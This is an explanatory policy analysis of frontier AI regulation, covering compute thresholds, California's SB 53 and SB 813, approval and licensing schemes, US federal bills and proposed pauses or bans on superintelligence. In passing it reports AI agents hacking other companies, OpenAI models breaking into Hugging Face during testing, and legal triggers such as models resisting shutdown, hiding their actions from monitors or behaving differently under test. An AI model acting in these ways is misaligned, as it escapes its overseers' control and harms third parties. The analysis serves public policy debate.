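| In application | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Model threshold | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Company threshold | None | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Under the code of practice, sent to the AI Office | Published | Published |
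| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower directive | Own provisions | General state labour law |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general |

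### Checking what developers publish

A published framework does little good if nobody can check whether the developer follows it. SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, starts to address this by having the state certify "independent verification organisations", outside experts who assess the risks of AI systems and models. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A verifier that wants to be hired again still has some reason to be lenient, though the state's procedures for withdrawing a certificate must take conflicts of interest into account.

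Developers do not have to hire a verifier, but SB 813 gives them a modest reason to. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that a developer was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. How much this helps developers will depend on the courts.

The statute gave California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up the scheme. Nine days after signing it, Newsom moved the deadline for the application rules and criteria to May 1, 2027, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. It also asked for advice on four changes to state law:

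- placing verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having them check the documents that SB 53 requires
- requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control

Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that included the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

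The advice, published on November 18, goes beyond those questions. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that independent testing continue through training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

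All of this would need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature agrees, California will adopt rules stricter than those in the bill Newsom vetoed less than three years earlier.

### Counting to 10^26

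These laws depend on a number that few people outside the laboratories ever calculate. For a language model, training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the line in California and ten times the EU's threshold.

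Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of even the EU's threshold.

Outsiders who don't know these figures can estimate training compute from the hardware instead, which is one of the methods behind Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. Suppose a developer runs 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of capacity. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, so the training run reaches 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At 30 percent of capacity, the total would be 7.5 × 10^25, and SB 53 would not cover the model. Outsiders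 can rarely tell the difference, so the state depends on the developer's own records for any model near the threshold.

SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward its threshold, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks.) A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold, although counting only the initial training would put it under.

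Compute thresholds are harder to apply to distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. SB 53 doesn't expressly count the larger model's compute, while the Commission's guidelines generally include the compute spent on generating synthetic training data. New York's bill of June 2025 expressly covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

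### Why a fixed threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about a sixth as many in a year.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Above California's threshold | Above the EU's threshold |
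|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | At the line | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | No | No |

It would take about 15 months to pass below the EU's line as well. The true rate is uncertain and may depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. An estimate based on the largest runs might therefore overstate how quickly a small laboratory can catch up.

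Whether the decay is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model that can do a certain dangerous thing, such as help design a pathogen, has to keep falling as efficiency improves, and the law will cover more and more companies. A threshold meant to single out the developers furthest ahead, on the theory that new dangers appear in their models first, should follow the frontier, which may mean raising it. SB 53 mainly serves the second purpose. But it defines catastrophic risk by absolute harm, and a pathogen can be just as deadly if the model that helped design it is two years behind the frontier.

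The EU and California both expected to adjust their thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. In California, the legislature has to make any change. The state's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which seems slow given a sixfold yearly improvement.

### The models that may already escape

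The problem is more urgent because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, according to a December 4 statement by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that public estimates had typically been too high. California counts reinforcement learning, so it matters whether Anthropic's figure includes it. A LessWrong user reports that someone at Anthropic confirmed on social media that it does (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

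If so, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, and would not be under RAISE. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a report when it released them, and would not require it to report a critical safety incident involving one. The EU's rules probably still apply to many of them, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower. But Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and any that used less than 10^25 would fall outside the EU's presumption too, so the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

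This doesn't exempt Anthropic itself from California's law, because "most" leaves room for exceptions and a single model above the line makes the company a frontier developer. Someone replying to backslashN's post guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the line and that several of the Opus models are below it, but nobody outside the company can check.

The same problem had come up earlier with DeepSeek. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. But a model can be easy to hijack and still not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so this is weaker evidence against the threshold than it looks. Kaplan's statement is more serious for SB 53 because it concerns some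 of the most capable models in the world.

### Measuring something other than compute

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and recommend that lawmakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. Compute is still used mainly because a company can calculate it before buying any chip time, and so can plan its testing and security for the training run. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, credits SB 53 with a clear and narrow scope for this reason, but accepts that the law's definition of a frontier model could be better.

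A threshold on capability would measure the danger more directly than one on compute. The law could cover any model that scores above a set level on tests of how much it helps amateurs build a weapon, or that can break into a well-defended network unaided. But nobody knows a model's score until the model exists, and by then the developer has already run some of the risks. Tests also reveal only the capabilities that testers manage to elicit. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to test badly, and all developers would have to test every model, however small, to learn whether the law applied. These problems shrink if the law uses compute to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide the developer's other obligations. The EU does something like this when it lets a developer argue that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is less capable than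 its compute suggests.

Pretraining loss, a measure between compute and capability, shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply. Unlike compute, loss reflects gains in efficiency. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so a developer could make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss. Two companies' figures are also comparable only if both measure loss on the same text.

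Counting users makes sense for harms that grow as more people use a model, such as bad advice to teenagers. The EU uses user counts as a supplementary measure. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it treats one with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union as having high impact. But user counts are a poor measure of catastrophic risk. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't count the people who run them.

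A cost threshold is easy for legislators to explain, and both SB 1047 and the first version of New York's bill used $100 million. Chips keep getting cheaper, though, so fewer models of a given size exceed a fixed threshold each year. Accountants can also disagree about which expenses count toward a model's cost. If a developer spends $70 million on the final training run and $60 million on failed attempts, the law applies only if the failed attempts count.

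### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose attaching the duties to the company instead of to each model. They suggest a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an example. They argue that much of what a regulator should worry about concerns the company as a whole, such as how well it guards its model weights and research secrets, what it does with unreleased models, and whether its managers listen to the safety staff. None of this depends on whether a model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. A company can also redesign a model to stay under a compute threshold much more easily than it can reduce its own size.

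California's SB 53 applies its company test only to developers of frontier models. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion a year on research and trains four leading models with 9 × 10^25 operations each. The law would not cover the laboratory, because it has never trained a frontier model, but a trigger based on spending would. Kaplan's statement makes this example plausible.

A company test based on revenue misses laboratories funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a longer list of measures to cover such companies, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion of capital raised for AI and over 500 staff working on AI. A longer list is more likely to include a bank or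 carmaker that does a lot of ordinary machine learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would need some test of what the company builds, which would bring back part of the old problem.

Bommasani and colleagues were unenthusiastic about thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics. DeepSeek's example suggests why, since a fairly small team can build a strong model. Newsom raised a more basic objection in 2024, that danger need not come from a large company. A start-up with 40 employees might train a specialised biology model with 10^24 operations, far below every compute threshold and every test of company size. Only a rule based on capability, or on what customers do with the model, would cover it.

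Company rules spare small firms, which weakens the complaint that regulating development entrenches large ones. California's legislators acknowledged the drawback in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

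## Requiring approval before training or release

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and report on each new model, but the developer can release the model without the state's approval. Under an approval requirement, the developer would have to wait until an authority consented. A pause is stricter still, because no developer may go ahead, even with good evidence of safety.

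Requiring approval allows development case by case and puts the burden of proof on the developer. That burden matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under a disclosure law the developer can release such a model, while under an approval law it must hold the model back until it has better evidence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe approval regulation as a licensing and certification system in which companies must demonstrate safety before marketing a product. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, but the paper mainly analyses how an approval system would fare in American courts.

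If the standard of proof is so high that no applicant can meet it, an approval requirement has the same effect as a pause.

### Before training, internal deployment or release

A legislature can require consent at three points, and the authority would have different things to examine at each.

| Consent needed before | What the authority can examine | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans for security, testing and stopping | The model's existence, and so its theft |
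| Internal deployment | An early or finished model in contained tests | Accidents and misuse inside the company |
| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | Harm by customers and by people who download it |

Before training there is no model to test, but the authority can ask how the developer will protect the weights from theft, how it will contain its experiments, and which test results would make it stop. The authority would have to decide largely on predictions, and would sometimes refuse a model that would have been harmless.

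Requiring approval before internal deployment would cover the stage at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, when a release requirement would have come too late. Internal deployment is hard to define, however, because developers constantly run unfinished versions of a model to see how training is going. A ban on all internal use without approval would therefore block tests that the authority needs to see. A workable rule would probably allow tests in a sealed environment and require approval before the model gets access to the internet or to the company's own code.

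The evidence about a model is best at release, and most of the American bills apply at that stage. Mark and Scher distinguish between giving customers access through the developer's servers and publishing the weights. Publishing the weights can't be undone, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence first.

### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

In the United States, a company first tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the Food and Drug Administration to test the medicine on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually start with fewer than 100 volunteers and grow to hundreds or thousands, so an early mistake harms few people. The company submits the results, and the agency decides whether the benefits for a particular disease outweigh the risks. After approval, the agency continues to collect reports of side effects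 and can withdraw the medicine.

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, the manufacturer's ability to build to that design. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which the agency takes to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. A nuclear plant traditionally needs a construction permit and later a separate operating licence.

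Mark and Scher would borrow from both drug and nuclear law. Drug developers have contact with their regulator at every stage of development, and nuclear plants must have features that limit the severity of an accident. For AI, such features might include isolation from outside networks and safeguards against anyone copying a model's weights out of the company. The nuclear construction permit is also the closest precedent for requiring approval before training, since the regulator judges a plant that doesn't exist yet.

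Other features of drug approval transfer less well to AI. A medicine's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer may update a model every few weeks, so the authority would have to decide which updates need a new application. The Food and Drug Administration also approves a medicine for a named condition, whereas a general-purpose model has no specific intended use for an applicant to test it against. A misused model may also harm people who never used it.

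### What an applicant could prove

A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop anyone from using the ability, or that the model would not use it without being told to. The first argument is the easiest to support. If a model fails at tasks that any builder of a biological weapon would have to complete, that is decent evidence that it lacks the ability, at least until someone finds a better way to prompt or retrain it. But the developer cannot make this argument for a model that succeeds at those tasks, and the authority would worry most about those models.

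Showing through behavioural tests that a model rarely fails takes a great many tests. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a model with failure rate *p* passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, a thousand tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, and ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million.

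Anthropic's break-ins show how easily a regulator could miss a rare failure. They occurred in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a regulator who ran 1,000 tests would have had a 96 percent chance of seeing no break-ins. The rate depended on both the models and a misconfigured internet connection, so a regulator with a sealed test environment might have seen none in a million runs.

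The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true if it can distinguish the two.

Aircraft engineers show that a failure is a one-in-a-billion event by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent systems, not by flying a billion hours. If two such systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. An AI developer could try the same calculation with two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous request in a million gets past both. But two filters built on the same model may well miss the same requests, in which case the second adds almost no protection. AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades of data engineers have on how often valves and sensors fail together.

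Regulators can approve a product that nobody fully understands. They have long allowed general anaesthetics, for example, because clinical experience shows what the drugs do to patients. Tests can provide similar evidence about AI when the danger is specific and testers know how to measure it, as with hacking. There is much less evidence of this kind for a broad claim that a model is safe, so a law requiring proof of that would come close to a ban.

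### What the bills in Congress would let the government stop

Apart from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a new federal regulator, the main US bills do not include a full approval requirement. Of these, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, most resembles one. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. By June 2026 it was still in committee and had not had a floor debate, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

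The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over any material the department requested, including code, training data and weights. Expert teams would attack each system as a sophisticated adversary would, and the developer would receive a formal report on the risks. Nobody could deploy a system without meeting these requirements, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

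S. 2938 does not set a standard that a system must meet before release, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its system the day after receiving an alarming report. The bill also defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a developer that refused to take part could keep using its system internally, though it would still face the daily fine for refusing. The bill does not itself require licences, but within 360 days of enactment the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

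The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would leave the burden of proof with the government. Companies would not need consent to release anything, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a restriction or shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference by a model with a lawful instruction to shut it down
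- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage
- concealment by a model of its abilities or actions from a monitoring system
- pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended

A worrying test result would not be enough, because all four exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion could cover even the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind. The government could argue that the models left the test when they reached another company's computers, but the bill doesn't define structured testing beyond red-teaming.

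The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. These rules would do little about copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

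On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards for developers. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

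A draft on the website of Warner's office (U.S. Senate, 2026), apparently a version of the same bill, defines a frontier model by capability instead of compute. It covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that S. 2938 would miss, though it has the drawbacks of any capability threshold.

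Cruz told the Senate that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address state laws. Cruz is working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Earlier in September, Senate negotiators had considered a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported. But Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

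The Secure AI Act, another of Warner's bills, would require access before release but not approval. The National Security Agency would get a frontier model at least 21 days before release. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, the developer would not need the agency's consent to release the model and would not have to fix anything the agency found. Early access would still be useful because it would give the government time to patch its own systems.

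### The voluntary system

The Trump administration has chosen to make early government access to AI models voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who get it early to strengthen their defences. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

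The order also specifies that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models, so on paper the government cannot use it to block a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system in practice. Two weeks after the export controls of June 12 forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

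"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. It is less certain that the term describes the whole system, because two cases in one month don't establish that every developer now needs permission. If this is licensing, it lacks the usual protections for applicants. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet. Five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards in a letter to the administration that month, described in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants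 Congress to provide for it openly, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

On September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In the joint commitment the White House released that day, they agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, Roll Call reported. When asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

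House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, described an industry statement of principles with "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review", according to Roll Call. He did not commit to legislation that would make those controls binding.

| Measure | Status | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | In committee | Release by a developer that refuses to take part in testing |
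| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | A model already in service, after a covered incident |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Blocked on September 29 | Perhaps a model that breaks the board's standards |
| Secure AI Act | Proposed | Release before the government has had its 21 days of access |
| Executive order of June 2 | In force | Nothing under the order itself |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing |

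### Whether a model licence is constitutional

American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people ask permission before they speak, which lawyers call a prior restraint. A rule requiring approval before an AI model is trained or released could be a prior restraint, depending partly on whether the model counts as speech.

In the closest case, from the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence for his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal court held that its source code was speech. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on appeal covered source code, which programmers read, but not object code, which only instructs a machine. That ruling never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher think that model weights are more like object code, because people don't exchange ideas by discussing a model's trillions of parameters one by one. Training algorithms,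 which engineers write and discuss, are more likely to be protected.

A requirement to get a licence before releasing model weights would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research about how to train models. To justify such a ban, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

The text a model writes raises a harder legal question. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech, and the First Amendment also protects readers. A court might therefore see a licence for a chatbot as similar to a licence for a printing press. They believe an approval requirement would probably still be upheld, as a licensing procedure with enough legal safeguards.

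But the safeguards could conflict with the purpose of approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt court review, and it made the censor prove that a film was unprotected. If that rule applied to AI models, the burden of proof would move from the developer to the government. The court demanded less in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), where permits did not depend on what anyone said. *Thomas* would have a good chance of covering a licence that depended on whether a model can break into computer networks, but not one that depended on the model's political opinions. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly impose political conditions of that kind.

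Congress would also have to pass a statute to create a licensing system. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance, so an agency that relied on its existing powers to require licenses could lose in court.

### Capture, delay and expertise

One objection is that the largest companies would come to control the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, warned Trump in September that a framework shared only with the biggest developers could lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. They asked him to publish the framework, which would remove the advantage of exclusive access. A threshold could also exempt small firms altogether.

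Regulators can come to depend on companies' knowledge of their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes of the aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and investigators found that the agency had not fully understood a change to the flight-control software. An AI regulator would be at least as dependent at first, because the people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer.

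Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for most products. The standard target for reviewing a new medicine is ten months, and a frontier model may be surpassed in that time. Officials also have reason to be slow, since the public will blame them for approving a dangerous model but will rarely notice if they delay a useful one. Holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws can reduce security if criminals soon get something similar. The June order partly addresses this by letting hospitals, banks and other trusted partners use such a model early.

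A statutory deadline would help, but legislators would have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. If the model can then go ahead by default, as the first human trials of a medicine can, an overworked agency will let some dangerous models through. If the default is refusal, the agency can block a model by doing nothing. Mark and Scher regard slow agency rulemaking as the largest obstacle to requiring approval, ahead of the First Amendment.

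The government has some of the expertise it would need. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency knows a great deal about hacking. No one has as much experience judging whether a model deceives its developer. S. 2938 would address this by having officials test models for about a year before recommending whether to license them. Officials would learn what standard is reasonable, but they could not refuse a model during that year, even if it failed every test.

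## What a development pause would prohibit

A pause, unlike a ban, ends at a set date or when a condition is met. A moratorium is a pause imposed by law. Politicians and campaigners use these words more loosely, and the "pauses" they have called for would stop quite different things. A laboratory could have complied with the best-known proposal by postponing its next big training run for six months. A 2026 British bill would make it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to set out to make a model better at hacking.

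The proposals differ in what they would stop, who would have to comply, what would start and end the pause, how long it would last, and what would happen to anyone who ignored it. The last row describes some AI companies' promises to stop their own work.

| Proposal | What stops | Who must obey | What starts it | How long | What ends it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, by choice | Their agreement, or failing that a government order | At least six months | The date | None |
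| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Everyone, once governments act | A future law | Open | Scientific consensus and public support | None given |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Owners and builders in the US | Enactment | Open | A new law that meets listed conditions | No fine or prison term |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Advanced AI development | Any person or company | Enactment | Open | A new regulator with rules in place | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
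| The same act, ban | Superintelligence and its "precursor characteristics" | Any person or company | Enactment | Permanent | Only repeal | The same |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Superintelligence, work on precursor skills, automated AI research | Anyone acting in the UK, including the government | Three months after royal assent | Permanent | Only repeal | Up to life in prison; fines of 10 percent of turnover |
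| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Models that improve themselves | AI companies and their staff | Enactment | Open | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval | Criminal penalties |
| A company's own safety framework | Development or release of a risky model | That company | Its own test results | Open | Safeguards that the company finds adequate | None |

### Six months, or until something changes

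The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols. A later U.S. Senate bill quotes their demand that the pause be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

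The letter gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took, so rivals could not use compute as a rough guide. In practice, each laboratory would have had to judge for itself whether its plans were covered.

No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. That April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so OpenAI may have followed part of the letter without agreeing to it. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which later beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks in Google's own tests. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

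The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. The prohibition has no end date, but it is strictly speaking a pause because meeting these conditions would end it. The statement doesn't specify how much agreement or support is enough, or who would judge, so a government that turned it into law would have to choose who decides. If 60 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence safe and 52 percent of the public wanted it, people could still disagree about whether the conditions had been met.

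A 2026 declaration, which the physicist Max Tegmark helped to organise, sets a stricter condition. It includes a moratorium on superintelligence until science has proved it safe, according to daily.dev's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. Tests cannot easily establish even that failures are rarer than one in a million, so such a moratorium might never end.

The American bills set conditions for ending a pause that officials or legislators can meet themselves, which makes the conditions easier to verify. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end once a new federal regulator was running and had rules and a procedure for reviewing models. That could still take years, as the EU's slow progress on technical standards for its AI Act suggests.

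### Stopping construction instead of training

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described their AI Data Center Moratorium Act as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" when they announced it in March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way, but it would not stop anyone from training a model.

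The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it draws more than 20 megawatts and either has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Twenty megawatts is enough for 1,000 such racks, ignoring the power for cooling. A weather service's 25-megawatt supercomputer with liquid cooling would count even if it never ran an AI model.

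Developers could keep using the chips they already have, and could train larger models by running those chips for longer. They could also find more efficient training methods. The ban on upgrades might hurt them more than the ban on new buildings, because it would probably stop them from replacing old chips with faster ones, though the bill doesn't define "upgrading" either.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions:

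- The government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Local communities can reject a data centre.
- New data centres receive no subsidies and create union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The conditions state what the sponsors want but cannot bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

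The bill has no fines or prison terms of its own. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which at present probably means every country.

### The American ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would pause advanced development, but Casar said it would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public.

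The permanent ban is broader than the act's title suggests, because it also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. An earlier announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also mentioned systems that subvert shutdown commands.

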